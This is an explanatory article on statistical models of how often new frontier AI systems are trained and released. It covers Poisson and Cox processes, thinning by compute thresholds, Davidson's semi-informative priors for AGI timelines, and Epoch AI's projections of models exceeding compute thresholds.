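# Stochastic models of the rate at which new frontier AI systems are trained

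## Counting new AI systems as random arrivals

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model whose capability or training computation is at or near the highest of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build most of these systems, and new ones appear at irregular times. A stochastic model treats the number of new systems in a month or a year as a random count. It describes that count by a rate, which is the expected number of new systems per unit of time, given what has happened so far.

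Models of the rate differ mainly in what makes it change. The rate may be constant, or it may rise and fall with the money and computing power that companies put in. It may also depend on the systems that already exist. For instance, if AI models help engineers build the next ones, the process can speed up even if outside conditions stay the same.

The timing of model releases looks irregular. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of its model documentation, puts versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of Gemini Flash at 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, with gaps of 63, 23 and 20 days. Shao (2026) points out in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not appeared by 2 September. That same week, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all launched models within three days of one another, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*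 (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting.

Companies plan their launches, but we can treat the dates as random because outsiders cannot foresee what will change them. Chips may arrive late, training runs may fail, safety tests may find problems, or a rival may launch first. A probability model describes this uncertainty precisely.

### What to count

An arrival is one counted event, which could be defined in at least four ways: as a training run, a release, a model above some level of computation, or a research improvement. These definitions give quite different counts.

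Developers build a large language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a raw model that predicts text, and reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). From here on, a training run is one computation that produces a new base model, and a release is the public launch of a model, whether or not it uses a new training run.

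In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) described the next model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and referred readers to the older card for the architecture and training data. By these descriptions, the two releases had one new base between them, so a count of training runs would miss the improvement in the second, which raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, from 31.1% to 77.1%.

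A count of releases can overstate how many new systems were trained. Google's list of model cards has fifteen entries with names from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.8, dated between November 2025 and September 2026, and several of them cover image or speech variants. For comparison, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a measure of raw text prediction for the company's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) counts 13 models in that series since GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, or about three a year. Thirteen is best read as a minimum, since a company can train base models that it never charts.

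Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, the unit to count is the training run. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and later development by the same provider is part of the same model.

Counting models above a compute threshold avoids having to judge which systems are new enough to count. Compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations, and laws set thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines how many models such thresholds will cover in the future. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the main public database of AI models, has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 entries, or 38%. That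 figure combines pretraining and fine-tuning, so it does not isolate the compute used in a single training run. A separate field names the older model on which an entry builds, and it is filled in for 709 entries. An empty field can mean that the model did not build on an older one or that the information is missing.

The count also depends on Epoch AI's inclusion rules. When a model family has several sizes or checkpoints, the database prefers the version that used the most compute, which makes it somewhat more like a list of training runs and less like a list of releases. It also includes other versions that are notable in their own right, so its entries correspond only loosely to training runs.

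Research improvements, such as a better training algorithm, would be the most natural thing to count in a theory of progress. But no public log of them is nearly as large as the databases of AI systems, so they appear mostly in theoretical models.

The training run seems the closest match to "a new system" when studying whether AI systems make their successors arrive sooner, but releases have the most reliable dates. Using either event as a proxy for the other requires justification.

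### The Poisson process

The simplest random count is the Poisson process. The lecture notes *The Poisson Process* define it by three conditions. The count starts at zero. The numbers of arrivals in separate periods are independent of each other. And the number in a period of length $t$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda t$, where $\lambda$ is the rate:

$$P(N(t)=n)=e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

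Suppose new systems arrive at a rate of 12 a year. The expected number in two months is then 2, and the chance of no arrivals is $e^{-2}$, about 14%. The chance of exactly one is 27%, and of exactly two also 27%. The chance of four or more is about 14%, so a two-month period with no arrivals is almost as likely as one with at least twice the expected number. A single month passes without an arrival 37% of the time, so a year with a constant rate has an average of between four and five empty months.

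The formula comes from adding up many small chances. If each day has a 12/365 chance of an arrival, independently of the others, the chance that 61 days in a row stay empty is $(1-12/365)^{61}$, or 13%. This approaches the Poisson value as the intervals shrink from days to shorter periods. More generally, Sheffield explains in *Poisson processes* that when a large number of unlikely and mostly independent events could each happen, the number that do happen is approximately Poisson.

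A constant arrival rate fits a single AI company rather badly, because it implies that the expected wait for the next system is the same however long it has been since the last one. But if a company is five months into a six-month training run, the expected wait is about one month. The assumption is more plausible for the whole industry. Evans (2024) notes in *Probability and Stochastic Processes II* that independent Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count, so four independent companies with a rate of three systems a year each would together have a rate of 12. Independence is doubtful, though, because companies watch each other's launches.

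The model is useful mostly as a baseline. Telecommunications engineers compare burstier traffic against it, and it helps analysts avoid seeing patterns that are not there. For example, how unusual the crowded week of September 2026 looks depends on how broadly one counts releases. If companies released models at a constant rate of one a week, any given week would have a 2% chance of four or more launches, or about one such week a year. At a rate of 12 a year, the chance in a given week would be about one in ten thousand.

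### Rates that change

A constant rate is only a starting point. For the general case, statisticians define the rate at time $t$ as the expected number of arrivals in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval, given the whole history of arrivals $\mathcal{H}(t)$:

$$\lambda^*(t)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{E[N(t+h)-N(t)\mid \mathcal{H}(t)]}{h}$$

In this notation, as Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, writes, the Poisson process is the case in which the rate ignores the past.

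The arrival rate can change with the calendar even if it doesn't depend on past arrivals. It might rise by a fixed percentage every year or dip every August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the rush of early September came partly from people returning from their summer holidays, which is a calendar effect. The number of arrivals in a period still has a Poisson distribution, and its mean is the area under the rate curve for that period. If the rate starts at 6 a year and grows exponentially, doubling every year, the expected number of arrivals is 8.7 in the first year and 17.3 in the second.

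The rate can also depend on something other than the number of past arrivals, such as investment or the supply of chips. If that factor is itself random, the result is a Cox process. For example, investment may follow a random path, and given that path, systems arrive as a Poisson process whose rate varies with investment. Many releases in spring then suggest that investment is high, and so predict many releases in summer, even though the spring releases don't cause the summer ones.

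Finally, the rate can depend on the arrivals themselves. In a self-exciting process, each arrival raises the rate for a while. In other models, the rate rises with the capability that existing systems have reached. Arrivals can also lower the rate. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) give the example of speeding tickets, since drivers are more careful after a fine. Similarly, a launch may lower the rate at which a company trains new systems while its engineers and chips are occupied.

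Only this dependence on the count's own arrivals is feedback. If one system were deleted from history, feedback would change when some later systems arrived, or whether they arrived at all. Their arrival times would stay the same if the rate depended only on a calendar trend or a truly external driver.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If investors fund AI partly because earlier systems impressed them, then each system affects later ones through investment, and a model that treats investment as an external input includes this feedback without representing it explicitly. Whether to call this "AI speeding up AI" is partly a matter of taste, but it is a different mechanism from an AI system writing the code for its successor, and the two require different evidence.

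### A steady count and growing capability

A count of arrivals is stationary if it follows the same distribution in every period. A Poisson process with a constant rate meets this condition, but one whose rate doubles every year does not.

Stationarity concerns the number of arrivals per period, not the running total, which keeps rising. It doesn't require arrivals to be independent. A self-exciting process is stationary as long as each arrival directly triggers fewer than one further arrival on average, because the bursts then die out. So finding that releases cluster would not show that their rate is rising over the years. Laub and colleagues warn that stationarity "has many different meanings in probability theory", and some disputes about whether AI progress is "steady" may arise from this ambiguity.

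The distinction matters most when capability is growing fast. Suppose that systems arrive at a constant rate of one a year and each doubles capability. After $t$ years capability is

$$C(t)=C_0\,2^{N(t)}$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of arrivals. After ten years the typical outcome is ten arrivals and a factor of 1,024. Chance alone spreads the results widely: with a probability of about 73% the number of arrivals lies between 7 and 13, and the factor between 128 and 8,192. Capability grows exponentially, yet the count behind it is perfectly stationary and contains no feedback at all. The average factor is larger than the typical one, $e^{10}$ or about 22,000, because a few lucky histories with many doublings dominate the average.

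Exponential growth in capability is therefore no evidence that new systems are arriving faster. Even a change in the pace of growth isn't enough to show this, because on a scale where each system adds a step, average progress per year equals the number of arrivals per year times the average step. Cotra and colleagues report that the error measure in OpenAI's series fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times faster. Either seven times as many base models per year or steps seven times as large would produce that change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing hints at larger steps from the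 second stage of training, but the index alone can't distinguish larger steps from more frequent arrivals.

Other fields also model timing and size separately. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models new data centers in Texas as Poisson arrivals with random sizes. The paper calculates its rate of about 26 a year by dividing an assumed growth in demand of 6 gigawatts a year by an average size of 0.225 gigawatts, not by counting openings. This is a reasonable way to set up a simulation, but a rate calculated this way is not evidence that arrivals are steady.

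### Counting only the systems above a threshold

Many counts include only systems above some threshold of size or capability. Statisticians call this kind of selection thinning. If each new system exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others and of the arrival times, the systems above it again form a Poisson process, with rate $p\lambda$.

The proof takes one line. Write $\mu=\lambda t$ for the expected number of all arrivals, and add up the ways in which exactly $k$ of them can exceed the threshold:

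$$\sum_{n\ge k} e^{-\mu}\frac{\mu^n}{n!}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}=e^{-\mu}\frac{(p\mu)^k}{k!}\sum_{j\ge 0}\frac{((1-p)\mu)^j}{j!}=e^{-p\mu}\frac{(p\mu)^k}{k!}$$

The last sum equals $e^{(1-p)\mu}$, which leaves the Poisson formula with mean $p\mu$. If an average of 12 systems arrive each year and each has a one-in-four chance of passing the threshold, an average of 3 pass each year, and the probability that none pass in a given year is about 5%.

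With a fixed compute threshold, $p$ rises as training runs grow, because a larger share of them passes the threshold. If companies keep training 12 models a year and the share rises from one in twelve to one in two, the count above the threshold rises from 1 a year to 6. A rising count may therefore reflect the size of models more than how often companies train them.

The simple thinning rule doesn't apply to a relative threshold, because whether a new model qualifies depends on the models before it. One page of Epoch AI's documentation defines a frontier model as one in the top 5 by training compute at its release, while another page uses the top 10. If every model's compute came from the same distribution, the hundredth model would have only a 5% chance of entering the top 5, and the chance would keep falling for later models. A steady stream of frontier models under this definition therefore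 requires compute to keep growing.

Incomplete records also lower the count. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add lesser ones, so counts for the latest months tend to be too low. It also cautions that its projected counts are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, where developers document fewer models. The chance that a model is recorded therefore falls as the frontier moves further above a threshold. This can distort the trend in the count, whereas a constant chance would only lower its level.

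### When counts vary too much

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. With an average of 12 arrivals a year, the standard deviation is about 3.5, so years with 9 or 15 arrivals are not unusual. Counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean, which means that crowded periods and empty ones are both more common than a constant rate would produce.

The variance of the count can exceed its mean because the rate differs between periods. The variance is then the average rate plus the variance of the rate. Another cause is arrivals that come in batches, as when one training run leads to several releases. Google's four Gemini 4 models, which 字母榜's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026) reports appeared in under 50 days, would be such a batch if they share a base. A third cause is self-excitation, in which arrivals trigger further arrivals. According to Laub and colleagues, if each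 arrival directly triggers $n$ others on average, with $n$ below 1, the ratio of variance to mean approaches $1/(1-n)^2$ over long periods.

These causes can produce identical figures. Each row below has an average of 12 arrivals a year.

| Process | Variance of the yearly count | Variance divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 12 a year | 12 | 1 |
| Rate of 6 in half of all years and 18 in the other half, at random | 48 | 4 |
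| 3 training runs a year, each followed at once by 4 releases | 48 | 4 |
| 6 spontaneous arrivals a year, each arrival soon triggering half a further one on average | 48 | 4 |

Only the last row contains feedback, and yearly totals cannot distinguish it from the others. Telling the rows apart requires exact dates, to see whether the rate jumps after an arrival and then fades; records of which releases share a base model; and an independent series for investment or compute, to see whether the years with many arrivals were also well funded.

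## A constant-chance model: Davidson's prior for the arrival of general AI

The most fully worked constant-chance model of AI progress concerns a single event rather than a stream of new systems. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked when researchers would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The model's mathematics needs only small changes to describe repeated arrivals, and its treatment of research inputs shows how a process can be stationary relative to research input but not relative to calendar time.

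Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The largest training run at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, at about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold that some laws now use. Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can do out of the model. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and who has since received only yearly figures on research inputs and the news that nobody has built AGI. He then estimates the probability that this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

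### Learning from failure

Treat each year as a trial with the same chance of success, $p$, which nobody knows. Laplace's rule of succession starts by regarding every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $N$ failures and no successes, the low values have become more credible, in proportion to $(1-p)^N$, and the average of $p$ is

$$E(p)=\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^N\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp}=\frac{1}{N+2}$$

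By 2020 there had been 64 failed years, which puts the chance for the next year at 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance drops to 1/67, and so on. The probability that all of the next sixteen years fail is

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81}\approx 0.80$$

so the rule gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036. The true chance $p$ stays constant throughout this calculation. Only the estimate of it falls, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

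Davidson rejects the 20% figure because the same rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. The answer also changes with the length of a trial. The ten-year chance is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

His remedy is to replace Laplace's starting point with a more general family of curves, the beta distributions, which he describes with two numbers. The first-trial probability, $1/\gamma$, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", $\alpha$, measures how firmly one holds that opinion. After $n$ failures the estimate is

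$$E(p)=\frac{1}{\gamma+n/\alpha}$$

Laplace's rule is the case $\gamma=2$, $\alpha=1$. Davidson's central choice is $\gamma=300$, $\alpha=1$, and 64 failures lower the estimate only from 1/300 to 1/364. The change is small because this prior already makes quick success unlikely, so a few decades without it are weak evidence. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

With one virtual success, the probability that the first success comes in trial $n$ is

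$$P(n)=\frac{\beta}{(\beta+n-1)(\beta+n)},\qquad \beta=\gamma-1$$

This is a beta-geometric distribution with a long tail. The median wait is 299 years, and the chance of still having no AGI after 1,200 years is 20%. If $p$ were known to be exactly 1/300, that chance would be under 2%.

The model's result depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability of 1/300, which comes from rough comparisons. These include eleven ambitious scientific and technological goals, which took a median of 75 years to reach, and a set of notable mathematical conjectures, each with about a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which puts the chance of general AI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%. Epoch AI's summary of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also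 stresses how much the choice of comparisons matters. It mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance by 2036.

### Counting trials in research instead of years

A trial need not be a year. It can be a unit of research input, such as one researcher working for a year, and this is the most useful idea in the report for modelling new AI systems. If $R(t)$ is the total input up to time $t$ and each unit has the same small chance $c$ of producing an arrival, the rate per calendar year is

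$$\lambda(t)=c\,\frac{dR}{dt}$$

The process is then stationary per unit of input, while its calendar rate rises and falls with spending.

The fourth and last columns below give the chance of success in each year if all earlier years failed. They are for a hypothetical field whose researchers have put in 100 researcher-years so far and whose yearly effort then doubles every year. The fourth column is based on a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per researcher-year, and the last on a 1 in 7,000 chance per 1% increase in the running total of researcher-years.

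| Year | Researcher-years in the year | Total at year's end | Equal chance per researcher-year | Equal chance per 1% increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,600 | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 14.8% | 1.0% |

The total doubles each year, and each doubling takes about 70 increases of 1%, so the last column is flat even though the field grows sixteenfold.

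Davidson considers the plain researcher-year and rejects it in favour of the percentage step. One reason is that, when the chance of success per trial is unknown, the plain version can leave a forecaster no more pessimistic after many more years of failure. If effort doubles every year without success, the estimated chance of success in the next year approaches 50% and stays there, because each new year brings as many trials as all previous years combined.

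His other reason is a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology $A$ grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\phi},\qquad \phi<1$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers, $\delta$ is a constant and $\phi$ describes how past progress affects present productivity. Dividing by $A^\phi$ and integrating gives $A=kR^{1/(1-\phi)}$, with $R$ the total researcher-years and $k$ another constant. A 1% rise in $R$ therefore always raises $A$ by the same percentage. With $\phi=0.5$, for instance, it raises $A$ by 2.01%. If each percentage gain in technology is equally likely to be the one that yields AGI, so is each percentage gain in total research. That last assumption is a judgement about how progress works, and the economics doesn't supply it.

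Under the percentage version the calendar rate is proportional to $R'(t)/R(t)$, the growth rate of the total. Steady exponential growth gives a constant calendar rate, and only a change in the growth rate moves it. Davidson's estimate still rises when he counts this way, because he takes AI research to be growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research and development in general. At 11%, a year contains about two and a half times as many 1% steps. The 64 past years then count as about 159 ordinary ones and the next sixteen as about 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

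$$1-\frac{299+159}{299+159+40}\approx 8\%$$

It roughly doubles instead of rising two-and-a-half-fold, because the past now contains more failures as well.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop a single system, and the central estimate is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson starts by weighting the three kinds of trial equally and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that the absence of AGI makes less credible. The overall probability is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Updating on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025 lowers the 2036 figure to 4.6%. These figures reflect only the model's inputs, and observing current systems provides much better evidence.

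The choice of unit matters just as much for a stream of frontier systems. If every fixed amount of compute yields one new system, arrivals speed up as compute grows, but if it takes a doubling of compute to yield one, steady exponential growth in compute produces arrivals at a constant rate. A record of dated arrivals can help decide between them, because the gaps between arrivals should have the same average length throughout when they are measured in the right unit of input.

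### Repeated arrivals

When arrivals repeat, a forecaster learns from successes as well as failures. Time is also continuous, so there is no natural trial, and the forecast from Laplace's rule depends on the trial length chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without one. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 11/21, or 52%, and it approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

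Their solution is to assume a Poisson process with an unknown constant rate $\lambda$. They use a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$, since it has the same form whether one measures time in months or in years. If $n$ arrivals occur in a time $T$, their likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$. Multiplying this by the prior gives $\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}$, which is a gamma distribution with mean $n/T$. For a known rate, the chance of no arrivals in the next $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so for an unknown one we average over the gamma distribution:

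$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{T^n}{\Gamma(n)}\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^n=\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-n}$$

Suppose again that new systems arrive at a rate of 12 a year. With a known rate, the chance of two months with no new system was 14%. If the rate is estimated from 12 arrivals in one year, the formula gives 16%. If it is estimated from three arrivals in three months, the chance is 22%, because the true rate could easily be much lower.

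The formula fails when $n=0$ because it implies that nothing will ever arrive. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual arrival, and for consistency they add it in every case, which makes the exponent $-(n+1)$. A flat prior on $\lambda$ gives the same result. But people often start the observation window at the first known event. That event was bound to be in the sample, so it gives no information about the rate, and leaving it out brings the exponent back to $-n$. The choice matters when data are scarce. For three arrivals in a fixed window of three months, the virtual arrival lowers the chance of two empty months from 22% to 13%.

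In one of their examples, Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Counting time from the first earthquake leaves two informative events in twelve years, so the chance of no such earthquake in the following seven and a half years is $(12/19.5)^2$, or 38%. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. With fourteen earthquakes since 1906, the two methods give much closer results, 44% and 40% (the latter with yearly trials).

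Davidson's central calculation has the same form. The probability of no AGI in sixteen years was $363/379$, which equals $(1+16/363)^{-1}$. It is as if one had watched for 363 years and seen one arrival, although the arrival and 299 of those years are imaginary.

The forecast rate, $n/T$, jumps whenever a new system appears and then declines until the next one, because the forecaster keeps updating the estimate of $\lambda$. Unlike in a self-exciting process, the arrivals do not cause one another. The forecast is also more spread out than a Poisson count, with a variance $1+t/T$ times its mean. After a year with 12 arrivals, for example, the forecast for the next year has mean 12 and variance 24. The extra variance comes only from uncertainty about $\lambda$, so yearly totals from a single long record would still vary like a Poisson count.

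### Whether the tickets are equal

A constant-chance model gives every trial the same probability of success. One objection, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, is that the rule treats events as independent, whereas technology presumably improves and makes AGI more and more likely. Strictly, the trials are independent only if $p$ is known. If $p$ is unknown, each failure lowers the forecast for the next trial, but in a real research programme a failed attempt may bring success closer.

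The history of the electric light supports both sides. Inventors in ancient Greece had essentially no chance of making a light bulb, however many tried. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make a short-lived one, and others produced many working designs before Thomas Edison's. Over that history the chance per attempt rose enormously. Edison's own search looks much closer to a series of attempts with equal chances. He tested thousands of materials for the filament, and the carbonised cotton thread that worked would have worked just as well if he had tried it first. A constant chance per attempt seems a fair description of a short search whose prerequisites are in place, but a poor one of the whole path to a new technology, which a model that starts counting in 1956 tries to cover.

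Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that relaxing it changes little. In one variant, AGI requires completing several independent tasks, each with its own unknown chance of completion. The yearly chance of completing them all starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. With the probability of AGI within the first century held at about 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

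These results are so close because the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain, and it could be only one. If the forecaster instead knew that three independent tasks remained, all unsolved since 1956, Laplace's 20% for each would give $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, for all three. So the reply works for the person in isolation, but much less well for anyone who can see how far research has come.

The objection is weaker against a constant rate of new frontier systems, since companies already know how to train them. The rate may still change as companies grow, but that change can be detected from a long record of arrivals. A model of a single event that has not happened cannot be checked this way. Sempere (2023) proposed a similar check for mathematics, counting how many of a set of open conjectures have been settled after three, five and ten years, and distrusting Laplace's rule if the number falls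 outside its 99% interval. The first count was due in January 2026. A number above the interval would suggest that the chance per year had risen, or that the rule's estimate was too low from the start.

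## Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass each compute threshold

If money and computing power determine how quickly companies train large models, a forecaster can estimate the number of new models by projecting those inputs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) does this for each year to 2030. Its central projection is that 10 models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. These totals are cumulative and start with xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

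The projection counts training runs. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. To be counted, a model must be notable and have a compute estimate. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model counts as notable if it passes any one of five tests: it beat the best earlier results, other researchers cited it often, it has historical importance, more than a million people used it each month, or its training cost exceeded a million dollars. In spring 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had an estimate. Counts near the frontier miss fewer models because a very expensive training run is enough to make a model notable.

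### Six inputs

The model starts with the largest training run of each year, whose compute is the product of three inputs:

$$C_{\max}(t)=I(t)\times h(t)\times d(t)$$

Here $I$ is investment, meaning the purchase price of the computing cluster, $h$ is the price-performance of the hardware in FLOP per second per dollar, and $d$ is the length of the run in seconds.

Investment was about \$3 billion at the start of 2025. The price-performance figures start from Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs \$24,000 to \$48,000 including its share of servers and cables, and runs at 20–60% of its peak speed during training. The starting run length is 100 days. With middle values, \$3 billion buys about 83,000 chips at \$36,000 each. Running at 40% of a peak of $1.4\times10^{15}$ FLOP per second, they perform about $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI separately estimates $4.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok-3,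 so the starting values look about right.

Investment has roughly tripled each year, while price-performance has improved 1.3-fold and the largest runs have become about 13% longer. Together, these rates multiply compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 that Epoch AI uses. The match doesn't confirm the investment figure, because the researchers inferred that figure from the trends in compute, hardware and duration. The \$200 billion projected for 2030 is also below the stated trend. Reaching it from \$3 billion in five years requires growth of only 2.3 times a year, whereas tripling every year would lead to about \$730 billion.

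The projection also depends on the total number of notable models released each year. There were 44 with known compute in 2023, and their number has grown by 18% a year since 2010. This trend gives 61 models in 2025 and 140 in 2030, although the table of scenarios lists 162 for 2030. Continued growth of 18% is a bold assumption, because the recorded number has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes the fall mostly to late recording, since a small model may need years to collect the thousand citations that would make it notable. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

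Epoch AI also projects how many models will use more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far. This number has grown by 11% a year, more slowly than the total, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 11 in 2030. The trend is weak, and the historical median is only 3.

The last input is the spread of training compute across all models. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model lay above or below it. They rescaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1, then made a histogram of each model's compute as a fraction of the largest. Most models used far less compute than the largest. For each future year, the researchers reshape the top of the histogram to match the projected number of models near the frontier. They assume that the shape otherwise stays the same. They found no clear trend in the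 shape, but it varied a lot from year to year.

### From a distribution to a count

To get a count, the model draws the projected number of models from the histogram, multiplies each by the compute of the largest run and counts those above the threshold. If $n$ models arrive in a year and each independently has a chance $p$ of passing, the count $K$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

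The chance $p$ rises as the largest run uses more compute. A model needs at least a quarter of the largest run's compute to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP when that run uses $4\times10^{26}$, but only a hundredth when it uses $10^{28}$.

The rise in $p$ explains most of the projected growth. The running totals imply about 20 new models above $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 155 across 2028 and 2029. If the number of notable models grows by 18% a year from 61 in 2025, the share above the threshold is about 28% in 2026, 59% in 2027 and 71% in 2028–29. The yearly count nearly quadruples between 2026 and 2028–29, with a factor of about 1.5 due to more models and about 2.6 due to larger ones. Once almost every notable model passes the threshold, the yearly count can grow only as fast as the total number of notable models, at 18% a year.

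### What is random

The binomial draws add little uncertainty. Their variance is $np(1-p)$, which is smaller than the mean $np$. For 2026, with a mean of 20, the standard deviation is 3.8, compared with 4.5 for a Poisson count with the same mean. The binomial figure is smaller because each scenario fixes the number of notable models in advance. If that number were a Poisson count, the number above the threshold would be Poisson too, by the thinning rule.

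Uncertainty about the inputs matters more than random variation among models, and it affects several years at once. Suppose 100 models arrive in each of two years, and the share above the threshold is either 50% in both years or 70% in both, with equal probability, depending on how much companies invest. The expected count is 60 a year. Random variation among models contributes an average variance of 23, and uncertainty about the share adds 100, so the standard deviation is about 11. The two years' counts have a correlation of 0.81, although neither year's models influence the other's. A forecaster who sees 70 models above the threshold in the first year should expect about 70 in the second, because investment was probably high.

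Epoch AI's projection is a discrete version of the Cox process that treats only some of the inputs as random. Its 80% intervals reflect uncertainty in price-performance, run duration and the spread of compute. Investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier follow a fixed path in each of three scenarios, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about which path is right.

### Three scenarios

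The median scenario assumes that past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but investment then stalls, and only one or two developers keep up. The aggressive scenario assumes that investors expect widespread automation and that many developers train models near the frontier.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
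| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | \$30 billion | \$200 billion | \$1 trillion |
| Notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First model above $10^{28}$ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Total above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above $10^{26}$ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so the range from 61 to 528 isn't a confidence interval. The low scenario sets all three inputs low, and the high scenario sets all three high. Epoch AI notes that low investment and few developers near the frontier need not go together, and it chose that combination because it gives the lowest count. Thirteen of its staff also made forecasts in March 2025, and the average of those forecasts roughly matches the median paths for investment and for models near the frontier.

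The number of notable models in 2030 would be 68 if it grew by three or four a year and 162 if it grew by 18% a year. The evidence for 18% growth depends heavily on the start date of the data. On data from 2010 to 2024, a straight line fits better than an exponential, scoring 59 against 71 on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure for comparing statistical models on which lower is better. Epoch AI calls this slightly better, but statisticians usually regard a gap of 12 as strong evidence. On data from 2000 onwards, the exponential fits better by the same margin, 112 to 124. The researchers preferred the exponential partly for that reason and partly because the number of AI publications has grown exponentially.

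The researchers varied one input at a time, from its lowest to its highest value, to see which inputs most affect the projected counts. The number of models near the frontier has a large effect at first, when a model needs a large share of the largest run's compute to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP. It has little effect by 2030, because most models above that threshold are no longer near the frontier. The total number of models and the spread of compute affect the counts throughout, and replacing the spread seen in 2010 with that of 2017 can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

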